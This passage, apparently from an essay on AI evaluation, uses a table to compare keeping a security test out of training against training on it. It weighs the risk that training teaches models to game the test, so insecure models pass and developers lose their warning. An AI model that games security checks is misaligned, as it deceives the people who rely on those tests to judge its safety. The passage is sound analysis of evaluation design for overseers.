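| | Secure before testing | Secure models that pass | Insecure models that pass | Secure among those that pass |
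|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test kept for checking | 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Trained on the test, which mostly teaches security | 75% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Trained on the test, which mostly teaches gaming | 30% | 100% | 100% | 30% |

Keeping the test out of training is better if training on it would mostly teach gaming, and worse if it would mostly teach security. The developer can't tell these cases apart from the test results, because every model trained on the test passes either way. The developer would need to measure security in some other way, at least in a sample of models.

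Keeping the test out of training also helps only if the developer can discard models that fail and train new ones. In the first row, 26 per cent of models pass, so it takes about four training runs on average to get one. A developer who has money for only one run, and must use the model even if it fails, gets a secure model 20 per cent of the time. Training on the test would raise that to 30 per cent even in the bad case, but the developer would no longer have a warning when the model was insecure.

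A reserved metric becomes less reliable if people use it to make choices, just as a benchmark does when a developer tries many versions of a model and keeps the one that scores highest. The developer can use the security test on small models to rule out bad training methods, and then write new test cases before judging the final model.
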